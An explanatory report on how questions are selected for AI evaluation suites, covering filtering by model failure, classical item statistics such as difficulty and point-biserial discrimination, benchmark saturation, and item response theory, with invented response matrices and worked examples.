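# Choosing the Questions: Item Selection and Adversarial Construction of AI Evaluation Suites

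## What an evaluation suite is and why the choice of items matters

An evaluation suite is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI systems to measure what they can do. Developers publish suite scores when they release a model, companies use the scores to choose between products, and regulators use them too. A suite that a research community adopts as a shared standard is usually called a benchmark. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues defined a benchmark as a dataset (the questions) plus a metric (a rule that turns the answers into one number).

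A model's score depends on which questions are in the suite. A different selection from the same material can change every score and sometimes which model ranks first. Two traditions have developed methods for selecting questions. In school and aptitude testing, test developers keep questions based on statistics about how people answered them. In the adversarial tradition, developers keep the questions that chosen models fail, or they choose the set that gives the best result in the worst case.

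### Items, keys and the response matrix

An item is a single question or task in a suite. Each item is marked separately, in this report usually as right or wrong. For example, FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The reference answer that the grader checks against is called the key. Experts wrote and vetted the problems, but some mistakes still got through. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection.

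Builders often collect a pool of candidate items and keep only some of them for the suite. Sometimes a person chooses which to keep. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, started from 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Bloom, who runs the site, picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. The paper calls this "a very personal and subjective judgement". Sometimes the selection depends on models' answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs evaluations on new models, took the 70 research-level physics questions of a benchmark called CritPt v2 and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. Those seven models were the panel, the models whose answers decide which items stay. The suite is later used to score other models as well, many of which do not exist when the items are selected.

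The results of any evaluation suite fit into a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this table the response matrix and gives its size for some suites. The matrix has 134 rows and 500 columns for SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software repairs, and 48 rows and 12,257 columns for MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam. In suites of longer tasks, a row often represents a model plus the software that lets it use tools, so the score depends partly on that software.

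Here is an invented matrix small enough to read at a glance, with 1 for a solved item and 0 for a failed one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Item 7 | Item 8 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

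### How two models change places

On the whole pool, A beats B by five items to four. Suppose the builder wants a harder suite and drops every item that model C solves, a crude form of filtering by model failure. Items 5 to 8 remain, and B now beats A by two to one. This happens because C is good at the same things as A, so removing what C can do also removes most of what A can do. If the builder had used model D as the panel instead, only items 1 and 5 would have been dropped, and A would lead by four to two. The ranking depends on which items are dropped, even though the models, questions and answer keys stay the same.

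In general, the gap between A's and B's scores is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, where *a* is the number of items in the suite that A solves and B fails, *b* is the number that B solves and A fails, and *n* is the total number of items. In the full pool, *a* is 3 (items 3, 4 and 7) and *b* is 2 (items 5 and 6), so A leads by one item in eight. Items that both models solve or both fail add equally to both scores, so the order of any two models depends only on which of their disagreements the builder keeps.

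Published results contain a milder version of the same effect. HLE-Diamond is a 1,000-question refinement of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but Claude scores 58% on the knowledge half and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. Claude therefore leads by four points overall, 68% to 64%. The models would have tied if the test had only reasoning questions, and Claude would have led by eight points if it had only knowledge questions. An even split is reasonable, but a different split would have changed the size of the lead.

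### Ceiling, floor and saturation

Every model in the invented matrix solves item 1, and every model fails item 8. Neither item helps rank the four models, since each adds the same amount to every score. If a suite consists mostly of items like item 1, able models all score near the maximum even when their abilities differ. This is a ceiling effect. A suite made up mostly of items like item 8 has a floor effect, where all models score near zero.

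Removing such items keeps the models in the same order but widens the gaps between their scores. On the 40 harder CritPt questions, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both can also solve the 30 dropped questions every time, their scores on the full 70 would be about 84% and 78%, and the gap would shrink from eleven points to six. Changing the items can also shift the scores of a whole index. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index. When it changed the tests in that index in January 2026, top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below even though the models had not got worse, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

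Saturation is a ceiling effect in which the leading models score so near the maximum that the suite no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions of which experts with doctorates answer 65% correctly, became saturated in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index that September, calling it an exceptional evaluation that "has now been saturated". The best scores in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* are 96.3% and 96.1%, both from GPT-6 Astra at different settings, followed by 95.3% from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One question is worth about half a percentage point, so the two models' best scores are roughly two questions apart.

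A gap of two questions is too small to rank two models reliably. The usual measure is the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the builder had drawn other questions of the same kind. For a score *s* on *n* questions it is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which gives 1.3 percentage points for 96.3% on 198 questions. The standard error of the difference between that top score and 95.3% is 2.0 points, so by the common 95% convention the gap would have to reach nearly four points before anyone should rely on it, and it is only one. Comparing the two models question by question is more precise, but it doesn't support the ranking either. At best, the models differ on only two questions and the top model got both right, which is as likely by chance as a coin landing heads twice in a row.

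*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison of gap and noise to define a saturated benchmark as one whose top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are alike but score lower than that, the benchmark is stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation, which in the paper's index means that the best and fifth-best models differ by less than about 0.6 of a standard error. The standard error is deliberately cautious, replacing *n* with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. The index measures only how close the top models are to each other, so some of the 29 may be stagnated rather than saturated. Benchmarks with more items tended to hold up better. Keeping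 the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence either way.

Saturation can also be good news. If the items were a fair test of some skill, near-perfect scores mean that models have mastered it, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But the builder can no longer use the suite to tell which model is better.

Items that no system can solve are less common now, but they still exist. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five AI systems on their 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and checked every proof by computer. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The other four systems solved none, so the results can't rank those four against each other. Unlike items that every system solves, unsolved items may become useful for ranking later, if a new model solves some that its rivals do not. Until then, they cost money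 to run without changing the ranking.

### What a suite is for

An item that every model solves doesn't help rank them, but it can still be useful because evaluation suites serve at least two other purposes. Much of the disagreement over how to choose items arises because people have different purposes in mind.

Ranking is the most visible of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* presents the company's index, which averages nine evaluations, as a way to compare language models. One question of this kind in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is how consistent the gap between leading and trailing models is from one field to the next. For such comparisons, the builder wants items that some models solve and others fail, preferably ones that strong models tend to solve and weak ones tend to fail. This property is called discrimination. Dropping the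 30 easy CritPt questions makes good sense for ranking.

Dropping easy questions makes much less sense if the aim is to estimate how well a model does a kind of work. Epoch AI's list opens with "Can AI do my job?", and jobs contain easy parts. A suite that answers this question has to include tasks in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the job, including those that every model can handle. Suppose again that GPT-6 Astra can reliably solve the 30 dropped physics questions. Then it can solve 84% of the full collection, and its score of 72% without those questions understates its ability. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured in the time a human would need, ran into this problem when it revised its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that the revision showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks to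 be measured, and accepts that the new suite estimates a slightly different quantity from the old one.

Other builders look for failures. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that new benchmarks must find "places where models still struggle". In safety work, red teams write prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that their results form an ordinary response matrix, with attack prompts as columns and safe or unsafe as entries. A prompt that defeats every model is useless for ranking but may be the most valuable item in the set. Because the testers chose prompts to cause failures, the failure rate on such a suite doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet one. A model that resists every known attack may also still fail against a new one.

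Whether to keep an item therefore depends on the suite's purpose. Someone who wants a ranking can discard items 1 and 8 of the invented matrix. Someone who wants to measure a level of performance has to keep both if the work contains such tasks. Someone looking for failures discards item 1 and studies item 8. Readers seldom know which purpose a suite was built for, and they can easily take a score from a ranking suite as a measure of how much of a job AI can do.

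### Where the two traditions come from

Raji and colleagues trace machine learning benchmarks to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran standard programs on rival machines before choosing one. In the 1980s, researchers on speech recognition and machine translation, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, settled on a common arrangement of public training data, competing teams and a neutral referee to score them. The tasks were narrow and practical. Later benchmarks, such as ImageNet for pictures and GLUE for language, came to stand for general ability, but Raji and colleagues thought their contents looked more like "samples of convenience" than a systematic choice. Models also outgrew these benchmarks, and the pace has since picked up. GPQA dates from the end of 2023, and a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* thought it impressive that it lasted two years. METR published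 its enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the set as "nearly saturated". For builders who need hard items quickly, an obvious source is whatever current models get wrong.

Examiners in school and aptitude testing had to make fair decisions about very large numbers of people, and a bad question could deny a candidate a place. Test developers therefore learned to try out questions and study the answers to each one before trusting the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that AI research should adopt this practice, and criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding item-level results once they have computed an average. To show that such data can be collected, the paper gathers 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The simplest statistics that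 testers compute from such data require only counting and a correlation.

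## Difficulty and discrimination in classical item analysis

Classical item analysis calculates two statistics for each item. Difficulty is the share of test-takers who solve the item, and discrimination measures how closely success on it is associated with success on the whole test. Test developers calculated both by hand long before they had computers. AI researchers now compute them from response matrices, with models in place of students.

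### The proportion correct

The difficulty of an item, written *p*, is the proportion of test-takers who solve it. If six of eight models solve an item, its *p* is 0.75. Despite the name, a high difficulty value means an easy item.

An item's variance measures how much the models' scores on it differ. It equals the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Every score is 0 or 1, so squaring leaves it unchanged, and both averages equal *p*, the fraction of models that pass. The variance is therefore *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at *p* = 0.1 or 0.9, and to zero when every model passes or every model fails.

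The variance also reflects how many pairs of models an item separates, meaning that one model solves it and the other fails. If *k* out of *N* models solve an item, it separates *k*(*N* − *k*) pairs. With eight models, an item that four solve separates 16 of the 28 pairs, an item that only one solves separates 7, and an item that all eight solve separates none. Test developers who want a ranking therefore tend to prefer items near *p* = 0.5. But *p* does not show which models succeeded, and an item that only the four weakest models solve also has a *p* of 0.5.

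### Comparing the top with the bottom

The upper-lower index, *D*, measures how much better stronger test-takers do on an item than weaker ones. The tester sorts everyone by total score, takes a group from the top and an equal-sized group from the bottom, and subtracts the bottom group's success rate on the item from the top group's. If 90% of the top group and 40% of the bottom group solve an item, *D* is 0.5. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the weaker group did better.

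Smaller groups from the far ends differ more in ability, but their success rates are noisier. In 1939 the statistician Truman Kelley argued for 27% of test-takers at each end. His argument assumes that ability follows a normal distribution and that the item is only weakly related to it. If each group holds a fraction *f* of the test-takers, the gap in average ability between the groups is proportional to *h*/*f*, where *h* is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The noise in the comparison is proportional to 1/√*f*. The ratio of gap to noise is therefore proportional to *h*/√*f*, which is 0.56 when each group is half of the test-takers, 0.64 at 27% and 0.55 at 10%.

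The ratio changes slowly near its peak, so the exact percentage matters little. Feldt (1963), in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis*, calculated that 27% is best only when the item's correlation with ability is close to zero. At a correlation of 0.4 the best figure is 20%, but 27% loses so little that Feldt recommended no change. Cureton (1957), in *The upper and lower twenty-seven per cent rule*, derived a best figure of 33% for abilities spread evenly instead of in a bell shape. Fowler, in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, simulated nine kinds of distribution and found roughly the same optimum for all except the even spread. The rule also saved work, because Fan (1952), in *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table*, supplied a table in which testers could look up an item's difficulty and discrimination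 from the success rates of the two 27% groups.

### Correlating an item with the total

With 27% groups, *D* ignores the middle 46% of the test-takers. The point-biserial correlation uses everyone. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between a score of 0 or 1 on the item and the total score on the test, and for such items it works out as

*r* = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *M*₁ is the average total of the models that solve the item, *M*₀ is the average total of those that fail it, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the totals. The term under the root is the item's variance, so very easy and very hard items tend to get lower values. When the relation between item and ability is weak, *D* with 27% groups is about as precise as a full correlation from 81% as many test-takers. That was a good bargain when people counted by hand. With a computer there is little reason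 to accept it, except that *D* is easier to explain.

The total includes the item itself, which inflates the correlation. If *n* items have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other, each still correlates 1/√*n* with the total. That is 0.32 for 10 items, 0.18 for 30 and 0.03 for 1,000. *Part-whole inflation*, in the documentation of the test-analysis program Lertap, warns that the effect is noticeable in tests of about 30 items or fewer. Henrysson's *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis* (1963) addresses the same problem. The usual remedy is to correlate the item with the total of all the other items, which gives the corrected item-total correlation, also called the item-rest correlation.

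### Five items and eight models

Suppose eight models, A to H, score 90%, 80% and so on down to 20% on a long suite. A builder tries five new items on them and computes *D* by comparing the top four models with the bottom four, since groups of 27% would contain only two models each.

| Models that solve the item | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | *D* | Point-biserial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
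| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| E, F, G, H | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.87 |

For the item that models A to D solve, those four average 75% on the long suite and the others average 35%. The standard deviation of the eight scores is 22.9 points, so the point-biserial correlation is (40/22.9) × 0.5, or 0.87. The correlation is undefined for an item that all or none of the models solve, because one of the two groups is empty.

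The item that only E to H solve separates as many pairs of models as the one that only A to D solve, but it puts every pair in the wrong order. Any single item is unlikely to show this pattern by chance, because only one of the 70 ways to pick four models out of eight picks the four weakest. Chance matters more in long suites. If four random models solved each of 1,000 items, about 14 items would show the pattern. Still, a strongly negative value usually means that something is wrong. The answer key may be mistaken, the strong models may have noticed an ambiguity that the weak ones missed, or the grader may reject the longer answers that strong models give. easystats' *item discrimination*, a help page for statistical software, advises users to check the scoring of such an item, then revise or remove it.

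Real suites contain items like this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzes 567 items from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, using answers from 66 models in OpenEval, the paper's archive of item-level results. For each item, it sorts the models into six groups by their score on the other items and plots each group's success rate. The rate climbs from the weakest group to the strongest for an item with a correlation of 0.84, but for two items with correlations near or below zero, some groups that did well on the rest of the exam did worse than weaker groups.

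A negative discrimination value is a reason to read the item and check its answer key. Sometimes the key is right, and strong models may really do worse, for instance by overcomplicating a plain question. A builder who wants to rank models would probably drop the item anyway, but one who is looking for failures should keep it.

### How item correlations make a test reliable

If a model could take a test many times with fresh questions, its score would vary around an average, which test theory calls the true score. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, define reliability as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. A reliability of 0.9 means differences in true scores account for 90% of the variance in observed scores, and error accounts for the rest.

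Items that correlate with one another make a test more reliable. When a tester adds up the item scores, their errors partly cancel, while whatever the items have in common accumulates. For *n* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, the reliability is *nr̄*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r̄*). Revelle and Condon calculate that a test needs 14 items to reach a reliability of 0.9 if the average correlation is 0.4, 21 if it is 0.3 and 36 if it is 0.2. By the same formula, a test with an average correlation of 0.05 needs 171 items. A builder who keeps only items that correlate well with the rest can therefore get equally reliable scores from a much shorter suite.

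Testers can also estimate reliability without looking at pairs of items, from the *p* values and the variance of the totals, *s*²:

reliability = (*n* / (*n* − 1)) × (1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / *s*²)

Ten items with *p* = 0.5 have variances that add up to 2.5. If the items were uncorrelated, the total scores would also have a variance of 2.5, and the reliability would be zero. An average correlation of 0.2 between items raises the variance of the total scores to 7 and the reliability to 0.71. An average correlation of 0.4 raises them to 11.5 and 0.87.

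A single misscored item can make a short test much less reliable. Revelle and Condon analyse a personality scale of six statements. Five are about agreeableness, and agreeing with one of those, "Am indifferent to the feelings of others", indicates low agreeableness. The scale has a reliability of 0.66 when scored correctly, but this drops to 0.44 if the tester forgets to reverse the scoring of that statement.

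High reliability doesn't guarantee a good test. Revelle and Condon point out that a test builder could get extremely high reliability by repeating the same question many times. The builder would then learn only how well models answer that question.

### Very hard items

The item that only model A solves has a *D* of only 0.25, but that is the highest value possible for an item with one solver out of eight. This item is the only one of the five that places A above B, so it is more useful for identifying the best model than the item with a *D* of 1, which A and B both solve. *D* and the point-biserial can't show this because they average over the whole panel, whereas item information, a statistic from item response theory, has a separate value at each level of ability.

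However, one success is weak evidence. If the only solver were chosen at random, it would be A one time in eight. The builder needs several items of this kind, or several attempts at the same one, before relying on the result.

In actual suites, very hard items often discriminate badly. Of the 567 MMLU items, 144 had a *p* below 0.2, meaning that fewer than 20% of the 66 models solved them, and their average item-rest correlation was −0.02. The average was 0.14 for items with a *p* between 0.2 and 0.4 but 0.46 for items between 0.6 and 0.8, even though the two ranges cover the same item variances. Guessing explains part of the difference. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that picks at random gets 25% right, and many of the correct answers on an item with a *p* of 0.3 may be lucky guesses. On items below 0.2, the models did worse than random guessing, so something must have drawn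 them to a wrong option, or to a correct option that isn't in the answer key.

A question that nearly all students fail can't separate many of them, so a harder question doesn't necessarily discriminate better. People often assume it does, and language models seem to make the same mistake. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) had models compare the discrimination of school questions, and every model did worse than chance. The paper attributes this to the models taking hard questions to be the discriminating ones.

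### Items that test another skill

Suppose models A, D, F and G solve a sixth item. They average 55% on the long suite, the same as the four models that fail it, so *D* and the point-biserial are both zero. The item may be faulty, or it may be a sound measure of a skill that the long suite hardly tests, such as reading a chart. Deleting every such item makes the suite more reliable but reduces the range of skills it covers.

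Whether to delete an item that lowers reliability depends on what the suite is meant to measure. Dropping the sixth statement in the personality scale, "Am exacting in my work", raises the reliability from 0.66 to 0.70. The statement belongs to conscientiousness, so it can be dropped from a measure of agreeableness. In a suite meant to cover general ability, deleting items for the same reason would remove the subjects with the fewest items. For example, a good history question may look like a bad item if nine tenths of the items are mathematics.

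Items can also correlate with each other for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, requires the solver to deduce from a few sentences which animal a character is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped 1,000 of these puzzles by which models solved them and found three clusters that largely matched the answers: "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, and those habits account for part of their scores. A good item-rest correlation therefore shows that an item agrees with the rest of the suite, much of which may measure the wrong thing.

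The total score may also combine several abilities. In MMLU-Pro, the same paper found four main dimensions, which looked more like kinds of reasoning than school subjects. An item can correlate only modestly with the total and still be an excellent measure of one of the four.

### When the set of models changes

All these statistics depend on the panel of models as well as the item. The item that A to D solve has zero variance in a panel of only E to H, because no model solves it, and in a panel of only A to D, because every model does. In the A to D panel, the item that only A solves has its *p* rise to 0.25 and its *D*, now comparing two models with two, rise to 0.5. As weak models drop out of use, the best item in the table therefore stops distinguishing between the models that remain, while a mediocre-looking one becomes valuable.

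Reliability changes in the same way. Suppose errors have a variance of 4. In a panel whose true scores have a variance of 16, reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. Among closely matched leading models with a true-score variance of 1, it is 1/5, or 0.2. A builder can raise reliability just by adding a few very weak models to the panel.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses OpenEval's data to test how much this matters for ordinary changes in the panel. The MMLU-Pro analysis used 72 models released after June 2024, and the paper repeats it on 1,000 random draws of 72 from a larger pool of 122. On average, the new difficulty values correlated 0.99 with the original ones, and the new discrimination values 0.97. Leaving out all models from any one developer made even less difference. The order of the items is therefore stable, but individual values are less so. The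 90% range for an item's discrimination was on average 0.23 wide, enough to move an item from weak to good. Because every draw came from the same pool, the test doesn't show how the values would change with a much stronger generation of models.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) computed item-rest correlations for reading questions from the answers of a varied set of language models, and compared them with the discrimination of the same questions among students. Within a given level of language proficiency, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.231. The questions that best separate students are mostly not the ones that best separate models, so someone building an AI evaluation can't simply reuse a school exam's item statistics.

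### Discrimination by question format in EduArt

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026), an art history suite, reports these statistics in full. It tested twelve models on 871 questions from Italian school exercises and American Advanced Placement exams. Most questions were easy, with a *p* of at least 0.7 for 511 of them and below 0.3 for only 65. Forty questions have no point-biserial because all twelve models solved them. The table gives the averages for the other 831.

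| Format | Items | Average point-biserial | Items below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 333 | 0.608 | 17 |
| Filling blanks freely | 75 | 0.532 | 2 |
| Placing words in a text | 106 | 0.505 | 6 |
| Filling blanks from a word list | 69 | 0.501 | 2 |
| Several correct choices | 117 | 0.471 | 8 |
| Finding wrong words in a text | 48 | 0.445 | 0 |
| True/false | 83 | 0.245 | 24 |

Overall, 82.3% of the items reached 0.30, the suite's threshold for a good item. Such thresholds are conventions, and they vary: EduArt counts an item as poor below 0.10, easystats below 0.20. With only twelve models, an item unrelated to ability would typically have a discrimination about 0.3 above or below zero by chance, so the label on a single item means little, though averages over dozens of items are more reliable.

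Spinaci and colleagues attribute the low value for true/false to partial credit, because each item is a series of statements and a model gets part of the point for each correct answer. Partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because every format except single choice gives it and the other five average at least 0.445. Guessing probably matters more. A model that guesses at random still gets about half the statements right, and luck adds noise to every score.

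Single-choice questions have the highest average point-biserial correlation, but they do little to separate the leading models. Five models scored between 94.3% and 96.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The high correlations come largely from the bottom of the table, where GPT-5.4 Nano scored 62.7% and Pixtral Large 28.6%. If each model's total is its average over the seven formats, a question that only Pixtral Large fails has a point-biserial of about 0.65. That is above the single-choice average, even though the other eleven models all answer the question correctly.

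Finding wrong words has a much lower average but spreads the strong models out. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 1.4 points apart on single choice, but on finding wrong words Gemini scored 78.8% and Claude 6.2%. Some of that gap may reflect trouble with an unusual answer format more than ignorance of art. But a builder who picked formats by their average discrimination would keep single choice and drop the format that best separates these two models.

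### Publishing the response matrix

Outside researchers cannot do these analyses if they have only an average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore proposes that evaluators publish, by default, each item's text, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. Researchers could then find items that no longer distinguish between models, or check whether a model's surprising lead comes from a few odd questions.

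One objection is that published questions end up in training data, so later models can memorise the answers. The paper argues that developers can also use a public list of items to filter their training data, and that evaluators can hold back some items, restrict access to registered researchers or delay publication for a fixed period. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work. The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses and don't need to rerun any models, but they would have to convert and check the files, and somebody would have to pay for a shared archive over many years.

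The objection about training data applies mainly to the text of the questions. Computing *p*, *D* and the item-rest correlation requires only the item scores (ones and zeros), which a builder can publish under item numbers without revealing the questions. EduArt comes close to this arrangement. Copyright prevents Spinaci and colleagues from sharing the questions, but they have released the twelve models' outputs and graded scores for every item, so anyone can recompute the discrimination values. To find out why 24 of the true/false items discriminate so poorly, a reader would need the questions, which are behind a login on the Italian publisher's website.

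## Item response theory and the information an item carries

Item response theory describes each item by a curve showing how the chance of solving it rises with ability. A test developer can use the curve to work out how much the item helps to measure weak, average or strong test-takers. Many large testing programmes use the theory to build and score their tests, according to ETS's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*.

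### Separating the item from the panel

An item's classical statistics change with the panel. In Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), for example, the same item has a *p* of 0.3 in a weak group and 0.8 in a strong one.

Item response theory gives every test-taker an ability, written θ (theta), estimated from their pattern of right and wrong answers. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. A common convention sets the test-takers' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so nearly everyone falls between −3 and 3. Each item has a difficulty on the same scale.

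Baker illustrates the advantage with two groups who answer the same item, one with abilities from −3 to −1 and the other from 1 to 3. The weak group's answers trace the lower end of the item's curve, and the strong group's trace the upper end. Both ends belong to the same curve, so fitting either group's answers gives the same difficulty, −0.39. With real data the two estimates would differ somewhat, and they may not agree at all if the item tests different skills in the two groups.

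Similarly, an able model scores high on an easy test and low on a hard one, but both tests should give about the same estimate of θ. Evaluators can therefore compare models that answered different questions, as long as all the item difficulties are on the same scale.

### From one parameter to four

The simplest curve comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. In the Rasch model, the probability of solving an item depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty *b*:

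*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below. The curves plotting this chance against ability are equally steep for all items, and a harder item's curve lies further to the right.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*, which sets the steepness:

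*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

With *a* = 2, the chance of success climbs from 12% one unit below the difficulty to 88% one unit above it.

Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science* that, in the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the responses give about ability. In the two-parameter model, where items also differ in steepness, or discrimination, the ability estimate also depends on which items a test-taker solved. Baker gives an example with three items whose difficulties are −1, 0 and 1 and whose discriminations are 1, 1.2 and 0.8. Someone who solves only the first and third items gets an ability estimate of 0.32, the value that makes those answers most probable. Solving only the first and second would give 0.99, because the second item discriminates better than the third, even though it is easier.

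Psychometricians disagree about whether items in the same test may differ in discrimination. Rasch's followers think that such items don't measure the same thing, so they remove the ones that don't fit their model. Others keep the items and estimate a separate discrimination parameter, *a*, for each. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler Rasch model where it fits well enough. The two schools can build different suites from the same pool, since a strict follower of Rasch would discard an item with unusually high discrimination, which the other school would value highly.

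Two more parameters allow for lucky guesses and for failures by able test-takers:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The guessing parameter *c* is the chance of success at very low ability, about 0.25 for a question with four options. The upper limit *d* is the chance at very high ability. It falls below 1 if, for example, the grader sometimes rejects correct answers. The three-parameter model fixes *d* at 1, and the two-parameter model also fixes *c* at 0.

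When AI models always give the same answer to the same question, the probability *P* is best understood as the share of models at a given ability that solve the item.

### How much one answer reveals

An item is useful for measuring ability if a small change in ability makes a visible difference to the result. Differentiating the two-parameter formula shows that the curve's slope is *aP*(1 − *P*). A small rise in ability therefore raises the expected score by that slope times the rise. Chance also moves the score, with a variance of *P*(1 − *P*). Item information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

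*I*(θ) = (*aP*(1 − *P*))² / (*P*(1 − *P*)) = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

Information is highest where θ equals *b*, because *P* is then 0.5, and the maximum is *a*²/4. Far from that point, an evaluator can predict the answer and learns little from the item.

The information in a suite, *I*, is the sum of the information in its items. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√*I*, so halving the error takes four times as much information. One of Baker's examples has five items with difficulties from −1 to 1 and discriminations of 1.5 or 2. Their total information is 2.38 at θ = 0, for a standard error of 0.65. At θ = 3 the total is only 0.16 and the standard error is 2.5, so the test gives a very imprecise estimate of ability at that level.

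### A steep easy item and a flatter hard one

Suppose a builder has room for one more item. Item X has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, while item Y has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2.

| Ability θ | Chance of solving X | Information from X | Chance of solving Y | Information from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 50% | 0.25 |
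| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 73% | 0.20 |

X is about ten times as informative as Y for a model of average ability, but Y is about twenty times as informative as X for a leading model at θ = 3. They are equally informative at an ability of about 1.4. To measure the average model with a standard error of 0.3, a builder would need 12 items like X or 106 like Y. The leading model would require more than 1,100 items like X but only 57 like Y. The better item is therefore the one whose difficulty is near the ability of the models the builder wants to tell apart.

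*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) plots the information in items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and notes that higher discrimination has only a modest effect when an item's difficulty is far from the model's ability. Higher discrimination can even reduce the information. Raising X's discrimination from 2 to 4 would quadruple its information at θ = 0, but at θ = 3 it would cut the information from 0.01 to 0.0001, because a steeper curve levels off sooner. A builder who selects items only for their high *a* may end up with a suite that every leading model solves.

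Guessing lowers the information further, especially for weak models. If Y were a multiple-choice question with a *c* of 0.25, its information would fall from 0.10 to 0.03 at θ = 0 and from 0.20 to 0.14 at θ = 3. An upper limit below 1 reduces information most for strong models. If models of very high ability still failed X 5% of the time, its information at θ = 3 would drop from 0.01 to 0.0004, because a strong model's failure would probably be an accident and therefore little evidence of lower ability.

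### Target information curves

Because information adds up across items, a builder can decide how precise the suite should be at each ability and then look for items that together reach that target. *Robust Automated Test Assembly for Testlet-Based Tests* (2017) recommends a target curve that peaks at the cutoff for a pass-or-fail decision. The curve can be flat if the suite is meant to measure a broad range of abilities. Software then searches the pool for a set of items that meets the target and other requirements, such as the number of questions of each type.

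If 20 items all have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, the standard error is 0.30 at θ = 0 and 0.70 at θ = 2. If their difficulties are instead spread evenly from −2 to 2, the standard errors are 0.39 and 0.51. The first suite would be better for deciding whether a model's ability exceeds 0, and the second for a leaderboard of very different models. Neither would be good for comparing several models close to θ = 3, which needs items with difficulties near 3.

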